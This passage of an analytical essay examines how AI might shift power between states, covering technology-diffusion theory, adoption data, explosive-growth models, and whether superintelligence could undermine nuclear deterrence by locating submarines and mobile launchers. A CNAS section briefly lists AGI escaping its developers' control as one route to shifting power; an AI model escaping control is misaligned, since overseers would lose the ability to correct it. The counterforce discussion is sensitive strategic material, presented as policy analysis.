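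Britain's rise in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries fits both theories, since Britain led in cotton and iron and also mechanised more widely than its rivals. Ding argues that the steam engine came too late to explain the first part of Britain's lead, because most British factories still ran on water power in the early decades. Ding also points out that although France had stronger scientific institutions, including the École Polytechnique, Britain had more ordinary mechanics, who learned through apprenticeships and later in mechanics' institutes and could install and repair machines in many trades.

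The second case is a better test of the theories. By 1914 German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and were among the leaders in electrical equipment, so leading-sector theory would predict that Germany would come out ahead. Both Germany and the United States overtook Britain in industry, but the United States became the largest and most productive economy of the three. Ding credits American machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that parts were interchangeable between copies of a product. Manufacturers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted them. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and the profession agreed on standards for parts such as screw threads, so a technique from one industry worked in another.

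Japan's challenge in the 1980s is the clearest case against leading-sector theory. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and took the lead in memory chips, yet Japan did not become the leading economy that many Americans expected. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, another review of the book, reports Ding's explanation that Japan could innovate but was worse at spreading its innovations than the United States, where businesses used computers more widely and had far more software engineers and computer scientists to help them do it.

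Three cases cannot settle a general theory. The United States also had a continental market, abundant resources and a much larger population than Germany, and Japan's stock and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Ding supplements the cases with statistical analysis, but the sample is still small because great powers rarely replace each other. The cases do show that a country can lead the most glamorous industries of its day and still fall behind, as Germany and Japan did.

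Diffusion took decades in all three periods, but it did not produce equality, which supporters sometimes overlook. Britain was predominant for a long time, and the United States for longer. Ding's theory predicts a slower contest in which rivals have time to respond, but it leaves open how unequal the result will be.

### Turning capability into national power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, applies a similar argument to AGI. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States or China could do with it. Having AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The state would have to find specific valuable tasks that the system could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and its attempts to turn AGI into power might sometimes fail.

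The report proposes five ways AGI could shift power. AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give a state more influence over the information that people around the world see, or provide new military capabilities. It could also escape its developers' control on a large scale. And its effects on society could change the politics of the country that built it.

AI failures and job losses can reduce a leader's power. A country that deploys AGI first would also be the first to suffer if the system misbehaved. If millions of its citizens lost their jobs, the country might become less able to reach agreement, which is why CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the social effects. So the net gain in power from AGI could be much smaller than the gain in output or weapons. A rival that deployed AGI later might even do better by avoiding the leader's mistakes.

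Pruet and colleagues group AI's possible effects by what governments do. AI could change how well a state can project force and deter attack, the resources its power depends on, and how well it understands other states. The senior national security figures they interviewed, including former military commanders, often returned to the adoption of AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

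Their main example for force is undersea sensing. If AI made progress in this field ten times faster by 2030, a century's worth of normal progress would arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. This hypothetical example illustrates a problem for both views of AI. Slow procurement would delay any navy that wanted the new sensors, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would equally delay the country that needed new submarines. If one side could deploy sensors faster than the other could replace its submarines, slow adoption would increase the first side's advantage.

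It is uncertain how much computing power a country would need to reach important AI thresholds. If this took far larger resources than anyone has invested so far, only the United States and perhaps China could get there, and others might fall further and further behind. If modest resources were enough, even small groups might develop destabilising weapons. Pruet and colleagues suggest two measurements. National Inference Compute would measure how much useful AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long its government needs to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with more chips than its rival might still be at a disadvantage in a crisis if private companies held most of them and took months to redirect them.

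The ordinary-technology view has most trouble with the third dimension. A government can use AI to read intelligence reports, infer a rival's plans or look for flaws in its codes without changing how farmers, hospitals or car factories work. British codebreakers invented public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure internet communication, years before anyone published it, and kept it secret. Pruet and colleagues point out that a capable enough AI could find secrets of this kind by reasoning alone, and outsiders might not notice.

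The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply unevenly. Economic growth needs millions of people to change what they do, and most military power needs factories and trained forces, but codebreaking may need only one agency and one data centre. A country could therefore gain an advantage in codebreaking quickly even if AI took thirty years to raise national productivity, though it would still depend on slower institutions to exploit a rival's secrets.

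### What users have gained so far

Access to AI has spread very quickly. According to Pruet and colleagues, roughly one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models by early 2026, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. People use AI for only a small share of their work, though that share is harder to establish. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

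Companies show a similar gap between use and results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 39 percent reported any effect on the whole company's operating profit, and most of those put it below 5 percent. These figures are managers' own estimates, and profit is a poor guide to national power because competition can pass a technology's benefits to customers without raising profits. Still, if AI had already reorganised these companies, more managers would probably have reported an effect.

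Programming should be the hardest case for the ordinary-technology view, because AI is further along there than in most professions, few regulations get in the way, and programmers like new tools. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that an early AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent. But completing a task is only a step inside the company, and users benefit only when working software reaches them. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals found that teams using more AI released software faster, but their releases were less stable and some of the extra code created extra repairs.

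Programmers' answers to such surveys may be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial had only 16 participants, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers today. It is still a reason to prefer measurements of released software to programmers' impressions of their own speed.

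In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain the gap by describing knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the middle layer, writing the code, but people still have to decide what to build and then get it accepted, running and maintained. They argue that better capabilities alone will not automate these outer layers, and that there is enough evidence to reject the idea of sudden mass layoffs once AI passes some threshold.

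The evidence supports them about the past three years. It cannot show that the outer layers will resist every future system, because nobody has yet seen a system that could decide and deliver as well as a good manager. An optimist would also expect delayed results at this stage. Pruet and colleagues compare today's users to the factory owners who replaced the steam engine with a single electric motor, and say that the benefits may lag far behind the potential. Weak profits in 2025 are therefore evidence against very fast diffusion, but they are little guide to how large the eventual effect will be.

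### Are the United States and China adopting AI differently?

If Ding is right, the contest between the two leading powers depends as much on how ordinary businesses use AI as on the laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou. The Chinese government has strongly emphasized use. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal of China's AI community as it is of Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will be.

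The target may not be met, and "penetration" can include devices with AI features their owners never use. China's advantage in factories is clearer. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, but it should be easier to add AI later in factories that already have robots, sensors and engineers to maintain them.

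The comparison looks more favorable to the United States in software. In a 2023 article, Ding described a "diffusion deficit" in China, which ranked much lower on adopting technology across its economy than on inventing it. He thought observers who counted patents and elite universities were overestimating China's long-run position. The United States also has far more computing power, and its companies have long experience buying software and moving work to the cloud. China may be better placed to use AI in manufacturing and the United States in offices and services, so a single ranking of the two could mislead.

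The United States leads in building AI models, but Americans are not the heaviest users. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age people in the United States used AI in late 2025, ranking it 24th. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with about 64 percent. Microsoft's data probably miss much of the use in China, where other companies' products dominate, so they can't be used to compare China with the United States. They do support Ding's claim that a country can adopt a technology faster than the country that invented it. But no rate of AI use will by itself make the Emirates a great power, because they have only perhaps ten million people.

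### Could AI do the adopting itself?

One objection to expecting slow diffusion is that advanced AI would supply the skill needed to adopt it. Earlier technologies spread slowly at a time when adoption required scarce human skill. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, for example, but an AI system that could do a skilled worker's whole job might do the redesign itself. It could study how an office works, write the software to connect its records, rewrite the procedures and train the remaining staff. A company could bring it in much as it brings in a new employee, without waiting for anyone to learn a new tool.

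The objection is especially serious for Ding's theory because in all three of his cases the advantage went to the country with the largest pool of competent engineers and technicians. If a state could run millions of automated engineers, its schools would matter less and the number of chips it had would matter more. Broad use might still matter more than first invention, even if having more human engineers no longer gave a country the advantage.

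Existing organisations could still refuse to change, but others might replace them. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that self-improving AI will not make adoption accelerate in the same way, because people and institutions are slow. The blog post's title refers to a way around this that the economist Joseph Schumpeter made famous, in which a new firm that uses the technology from its first day takes the customers of an old firm that never learned to use it.

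Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better model does not change the law on medical devices, get two agencies to share their records or make a clinical trial run faster. Earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so the steps that remain slow are often the regulated ones. In some fields the gains cancel out, as when AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write more documents and the outcome is no fairer. They therefore doubt that even recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

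This reply is convincing for hospitals and courts, but less so for a government that believes its survival is at stake. Although regulations are external to the technology, a state can waive them, seize land and order companies to cooperate. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. That expansion was far faster than electrification, but it still took four years and a world war. Competition puts similar pressure on firms. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of decisions, but a firm that handed its decisions to AI might outperform more cautious rivals, which might then have to do the same.

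Capable AI would not remove every delay, but the remaining delays might not last for decades. A reasonable guess is that diffusion would become much faster in software and new firms, somewhat faster in factories and armed forces, and hardly faster where the law requires a human signature or a long trial. The effect on national power would depend on how much of that power comes from each of these areas.

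### What slow diffusion would do to the balance

If the ordinary-technology view is broadly right, AI will shift power between states gradually. The leader's economy might grow somewhat faster than its rivals' for many years, and its armed forces might improve one programme at a time. The rivals would have time to buy or copy the technology, train people and make alliances. Even CNAS, which assumes that AGI arrives, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal it if China gets it first. That advice only makes sense if a state can still benefit from getting AGI second.

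Many countries would probably benefit. A country could profit from AI without building a leading model, as many profited from electricity without inventing the dynamo. The economist Neil Thompson told Pruet and colleagues that discoveries made with AI might start to appear in places that have not produced many before. He also warned that the balance of power could change quickly if this happened everywhere at once.

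If AI spreads this way, there would also be no single moment when one country wins, just as there was none with electricity. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we might not know that someone had built AGI even afterwards. Gradual progress could make war less likely. Pruet and colleagues reason that a state that is behind has little to gain by attacking the leader when AI's benefits arrive gradually, but that the prospect of a sudden decisive advantage gives it a much stronger motive. A government that wrongly expected such an advantage could still start a conflict over it.

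Gradual change might still leave power lopsided, as it did when the United States overtook Britain. Some changes might also be sudden. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields, such as cybersecurity, and unremarkable elsewhere. A spike in a militarily important field could upset a military balance while the rest of the economy changed little. The clearest sign that the ordinary-technology view was wrong would be one country's total output, not just that of its AI companies, starting to grow several times faster than every other country's.

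## Could one country outgrow all the others?

A country whose output grew several times faster than everyone else's might come to dominate the world without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, explains how this could happen. It covers only whether the economics could work, leaving out the possibility that other states would use force to stop the leader.

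### How long it would take

When countries grow at the same percentage rate, their shares of world output stay the same. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AI that raised growth to 30 percent everywhere would make every country richer without changing any country's share.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, or one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. To reach 90 percent, it would have to produce nine dollars for every one produced elsewhere, so it would have to grow 27-fold relative to the rest. If it grows at an annual rate g and the others at h, the number of years this takes is

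t = ln 27 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

| Leader's annual growth (others grow 3 percent) | Years to go from 25 to 50 percent | Years to reach 90 percent | Years to reach 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 57 | 171 | 296 |
| 10 percent | 17 | 50 | 87 |
| 30 percent | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 100 percent | 1.7 | 5 | 9 |

The gap between growth rates matters more than how fast the leader grows. If the leader grew at 30 percent a year and the others sped up to 25 percent, the leader would take 84 years to reach 90 percent of world output. An ordinary technology that added two percentage points to a country's growth would be a great success, but it would not let that country outgrow the world on any timescale that governments plan for.

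### Why acceleration favours whoever is ahead

Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps getting faster. At present a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. Once AI and robots could do all the work, it could turn output into labour, which would produce more output. He illustrates the result with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

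Countries that follow this equation are all on the same curve, and the larger ones are further along it. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, an economy 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead. As with software, the lead stays at 14 years while the ratio of their outputs grows. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and Forethought calculates that the leader would be 128 times as large.

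### Robots that build robots

The physical version of this loop is the industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build factories and robots that build still more. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast this could go. He starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys electricity, ore and machining. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

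He finds that output could double roughly every year, using 2017 production methods and no new technology. Growth is much slower today because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital, and because more factories would be useless without people to staff them. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, and factories could make any number of them.

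The estimate depends on the assumptions. Binder's article and the technical series behind it, especially *The AI industrial explosion part 1* and *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, give the following doubling times.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Full automation, 2017 methods, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Electricity from solar, batteries and nuclear replaces fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years |
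| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | Just over 2 years |
| Production redesigned for robots | 4 to 8 months |

Today's economy could not grow this fast at first, because it has few robots and makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition sector by sector. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity takes about four years because power stations need so much capital. The second doubling takes about two more years.

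All these figures assume AI that can do every job in the economy, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. The figures also depend on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker, and plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. The figures are good evidence that factories and machines could reproduce quickly if labour were no obstacle, but they don't show that labour will stop being an obstacle.

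Growth with a constant doubling time can also be very fast, but its rate does not rise. If every country automated at once, their shares of world output would not change. If the United States started two years before everyone else and its output then doubled yearly, its output would quadruple relative to the rest, giving it 57 percent of the world total. It would need a head start of almost five years to reach 90 percent. A six-month head start would be enough only if output doubled every five or six weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but he expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI.

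The country with the best AI might not be the one that benefits. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. China would begin with more factories than the United States, and a slow first doubling would give it time to get AI good enough to run them.

### Materials and construction

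Most raw materials would slow this growth only slightly. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost barely affect the total. As miners moved to poorer ores, they might need two or three times as much equipment to extract copper, nickel, lead and zinc, but *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that this would cut a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious problem. Building four times today's capital stock would largely exhaust oil reserves, so the economy would have to switch to electricity or to substitutes.

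Slow construction matters more. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. If factories run around the clock, realistic construction delays lengthen the first doubling of electricity from 2.4 years to about 4. Each delay also means more lost production when the economy is growing quickly, because a half-finished factory ties up machines that could have been making other machines.

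Chips could be the tightest constraint. A commenter on Binder's series argued that extra money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry with such long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. He conceded that he hadn't studied the industry in detail and that a bottleneck within a larger sector might not show up in his data. An input's share of total cost is a poor guide to whether it will be a bottleneck, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop a production line.

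### When the scarcest task sets the limit

Many economists expect much slower growth because some tasks will be harder to automate than others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of essential tasks in which the "weak links" limit the total. A simple case of their model, with only two tasks, is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Suppose machines do the first task, people do the second, and each starts with a productivity of 1, so output is 0.5. If the machines become 100 times as productive, output rises to 0.99. If they become infinitely productive, it rises to 1, so no improvement in the machines can more than double output unless people also get faster at the second task.

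When Jones and Tonetti fit the full model to American data and assume that AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. These numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses this reasoning while accepting that AI will keep improving quickly.

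Some people who follow AI closely think this is too cautious. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent, on the grounds that automation will come earlier.

Much of the disagreement is about when, or whether, the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces an explosion once no weak links remain, and Binder assumes from the start that none do. Weak links are most likely to survive in physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price, the economy will still need people however much computing power it has. Binder answers that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century and lacked only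 a mind to control them. That is plausible for most factory work, but nobody has yet shown that it is true of all factory work.

However, one country might come to dominate the world economy even if a weak link ruled out infinite growth. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That would raise a country's share of world output from 25 to 87 percent if other countries did not grow. If people had to do one task in five, the limit would be fivefold, and the country's share would rise to just over 60 percent. These figures assume that workers can switch to whatever tasks remain, which would be difficult if those tasks needed rare skills.

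### Trading partners

Countries that trade freely grow together, more like one large economy than several small ones. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, stopped trading with the rest, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and, with growth accelerating, outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others without trading with them.

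Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI might outgrow all the others. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72 percent of the world's output. The comparison is generous, since Britain began with a tiny share and never produced much more than a tenth of world output. A coalition is more realistic, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. But its members might worry about the precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to their partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the coalition together.

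No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would be expensive. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and without ASML, America would have to repeat decades of work. China has similar power over materials. Latitude Media's *The AI race is really an electro-industrial race led by China* describes Chinese export controls on rare earths, graphite, gallium and germanium. Imports of these materials are worth only hundreds of millions of dollars, but motors, weapons and data centres need them. According to Breakthrough Journal's *The Aluminum Tech Stack*, the metal and chemical industries behind chips, batteries and magnets are often heavily concentrated in China too.

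Davidson considers a case in which a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its majority and could still outgrow the rest. If its economy was doubling every year, it would recover fairly soon. It could also break away gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. The sudden-break scenario assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader lacked an essential material that its rivals had, it might lose far more.

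### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each technology, while its rivals can start from a finished product or a published result. For example, when OpenAI announced its o1 model, it showed a graph of how performance rose with extra computation, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

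The leader's own companies would help its rivals catch up. AI advice is worth most to those with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to tell German manufacturers how to make advanced robots in their existing factories. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany, where the government could tax the output. To stop this, Washington would have to ban very profitable sales and risk losing the customers to China. Davidson thinks this would take more coordination than the United States currently has. Such a ban might happen if the allies extended their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and set out to dominate the world.

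A co-author of *AI 2027* objected in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that if AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart and copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. He accepted that AI six months out of date might be too slow while software was improving explosively. But he argued that once that stopped, the follower would soon have equally good AI and could catch up if industrial growth continued for years.

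Binder's estimates support Davidson on this point, because a six-month lead in AI would end long before the leader had doubled its electricity supply. The co-author expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, with superintelligence inventing much faster ways to build things. That could reverse the result, but it depends on technology that Binder deliberately leaves out and nobody can yet assess.

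### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could build industry in space would have far more energy and other resources to use. But this would not necessarily increase its share of world output. A country with 60 percent of world output might take 60 percent of the resources in space, unless whoever arrived first could keep the others out. Davidson leaves open whether they could.

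Space matters in his argument mainly because technology may eventually reach a limit. The leader would then stop growing and the others would catch up. But if the leader had already taken most of the solar system's energy, it would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty in space, though a country with 90 percent of world output might not feel bound by it.

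### Would a larger economy be obeyed?

A country whose share of world output falls from 75 to 10 percent may still be richer than before, with the same army and weapons. But Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in everything from artillery shells to drones and would need few soldiers to use them. That advantage would probably be decisive in a long conventional war.

Using greater economic output to make other countries obey is harder without a war. South Korea's economy is more than fifty times the size of North Korea's, yet South Korea cannot make the North disarm. A country with 90 percent of world output would have an economy only nine times the size of everyone else's combined. North Korea has nuclear weapons and Chinese support. A country facing a leader that had outgrown the whole world would have no such patron, but it might still have nuclear weapons.

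The leader would have most influence over states that relied on it. A government whose power stations and farms ran on the leader's machines would find it hard to refuse a demand, while one that had accepted slower growth to keep its own industry could hold out much longer. Even the *AI 2027* co-author accepts that a small country that outgrew the others would eventually have to use its economic lead to take control of territory, or of space, before they caught up. By then its rivals would have watched it build factories and power stations for years, and any with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them.

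## Could superintelligence defeat rivals that have nuclear weapons?

A country with far better AI and far more factories than its rivals could probably win most conventional wars. Defeating a nuclear-armed rival is harder, because a government whose army is losing can still destroy the winner's cities. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this obstacle, but several specialists in war and nuclear strategy doubt it.

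### War without nuclear weapons

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives details of the Gulf War that make his comparison more striking. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's manpower against dug-in troops, but the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It lost only 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. It had fairly ordinary advantages, such as guided munitions, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

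The coalition also benefited from fighting in open desert, after more than five weeks of bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer another comparison, which has a similar weakness. They suggest that the only country with superintelligence could outmatch the others as badly as the Conquistadors outmatched the Aztecs. But the Spaniards took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of many thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed much of the city's population.

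Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it is easy to overstate what AGI would do on a battlefield. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), he considers the benefits of better decisions and faster decisions separately. Better decisions help less than one might expect because competent enemies avoid being predictable. Nobody, however intelligent, can expect to win more than a third of the rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses at random. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on the French and British misjudging where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

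Speed also gives only a limited advantage. Swarms of drones could overwhelm local defences by acting faster than any human, but in Ukraine both sides have countered each new drone with jamming or simple netting. Modern armies also destroy equipment so quickly that the strength of a force built around AGI would depend on a constant supply of replacements.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection. He guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders, since attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground. He also expects hacking to make commanders more cautious, because they could not tell whether the enemy had caused a system failure.

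These arguments are strongest when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Choosing at random protects a player only if the options are about equally good, and an army whose tanks are destroyed before their crews see the enemy will lose whichever road it takes. Countermeasures keep up in Ukraine because both sides innovate at similar speeds. If one country completed decades of military research while its rival completed two years' worth, the first country would probably win a conventional war, provided its factories could build what it had designed.

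### When only one country had the bomb

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the nearest thing to a test of what a country can achieve with a weapon nobody else has, and the United States compelled very little with it. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but an airlift of food and coal kept the city going, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade after almost a year.

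The United States had limited means and limited will to do more. In mid-1948 it had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

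The American nuclear monopoly may have been more useful for protection. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe or shoot down the planes of the Berlin airlift, though nobody can show that the bomb was the reason.

A superintelligence would be a more flexible tool than a few dozen nuclear bombs. A government that would not kill a million people to end a blockade might be willing to disable the blockading army's radios. The precedent is therefore better evidence of leaders' reluctance to kill on a huge scale than of what they would do with precise weapons.

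The American nuclear monopoly also ended before 1953, the year US intelligence had thought most likely for the first Soviet bomb. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, British and American aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet test, and some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. Nothing like those filters would detect the first superintelligence, so a country might not notice that a rival had caught up or pulled ahead.

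### How a second strike survives

Countries protect their ability to retaliate by making nuclear weapons hard to destroy, hard to find or quick to launch. Missile silos are in known places, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and the missile inside may already have left. Several countries plan to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors show an attack coming, before any warhead has landed. Britain relies entirely on submarines, which are fragile once found but very difficult to find. Bombers can take off at short notice. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Winter-Levy says the United States has avoided this because Americans would object to nuclear weapons being driven past their homes.

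A mixed nuclear force is safer than a larger force of one kind because its parts fail for different reasons. A breakthrough in ocean sensing could help an attacker find submarines but not destroy silos, which takes accurate missiles. The attacker has to defeat every part within minutes, before the survivors can fire.

As long as some nuclear weapons can survive an attack, Fearon argues, a conflict between great powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid a stronger one. For example, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still cannot push Russia very far on matters the Russians consider vital.

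Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same 80,000 Hours interview, says there are three ways out of this situation: a "splendid first strike" that destroys the rival's whole arsenal, an attack on the communication links that carry the order to retaliate, and missile defence.

A nuclear rival is easiest to disarm when it doesn't expect an attack. Pimpale's longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, while most submarines are in port and most bombers are on known airfields. The attacker would not know the positions of a few submarines at sea. An alert would send the launchers onto the roads and more submarines out to sea, making a disarming strike much harder. A worried country could stay on alert permanently, although this is expensive and increases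 the risk of accidents. An attacker might also have to disarm several countries at once. For example, an attack on the United States would commit Britain and France to its defence under the NATO treaty.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly detect submarines by listening for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it is distorted by the ocean and mixed with background noise, increasingly from commercial shipping. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater.

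AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and in some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake that satellite radar can detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large constellations of radar satellites, along with satellites that use laser pulses. He says certain lasers can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down, but only in clear weather.

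A brief satellite sighting of a submarine soon becomes outdated. At 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere within an area of about 80 square nautical miles after an hour, and about 45,000 after a day. Pimpale therefore thinks that only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously. Winter-Levy replies that making submarines detectable in even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that most current drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their location.

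The defender can make its submarines harder to find without matching the attacker's AI. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, or keep its submarines in home waters where its own forces can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being found at sea could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

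However, the Soviet navy set a worrying precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, so its submarines were easier to find for years. Winter-Levy thinks the US Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, since it would also have had to destroy the Soviet missiles on land.

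### Finding mobile launchers

AI is already good at tasks like recognising a missile truck in a satellite picture. An algorithm would have plenty of examples to learn from, because intelligence agencies collect far more images than their analysts can examine and China parades its launchers through Beijing. Launchers have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but radar satellites work in both conditions.

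An attacker doesn't need to know a launcher's exact position. In most unclassified studies, the attacker estimates the area the launcher must be in and covers all of it with nuclear warheads. AI would help by shrinking this area, so a limited number of warheads could cover more launchers.

The cheapest countermeasures are nets over roads, and trucks built to look like launchers. Each convincing fake gives the attacker another target to watch and perhaps hit. Tunnels hide real launchers, and driving them faster between hiding places enlarges the area the attacker must cover. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, which would be very provocative.

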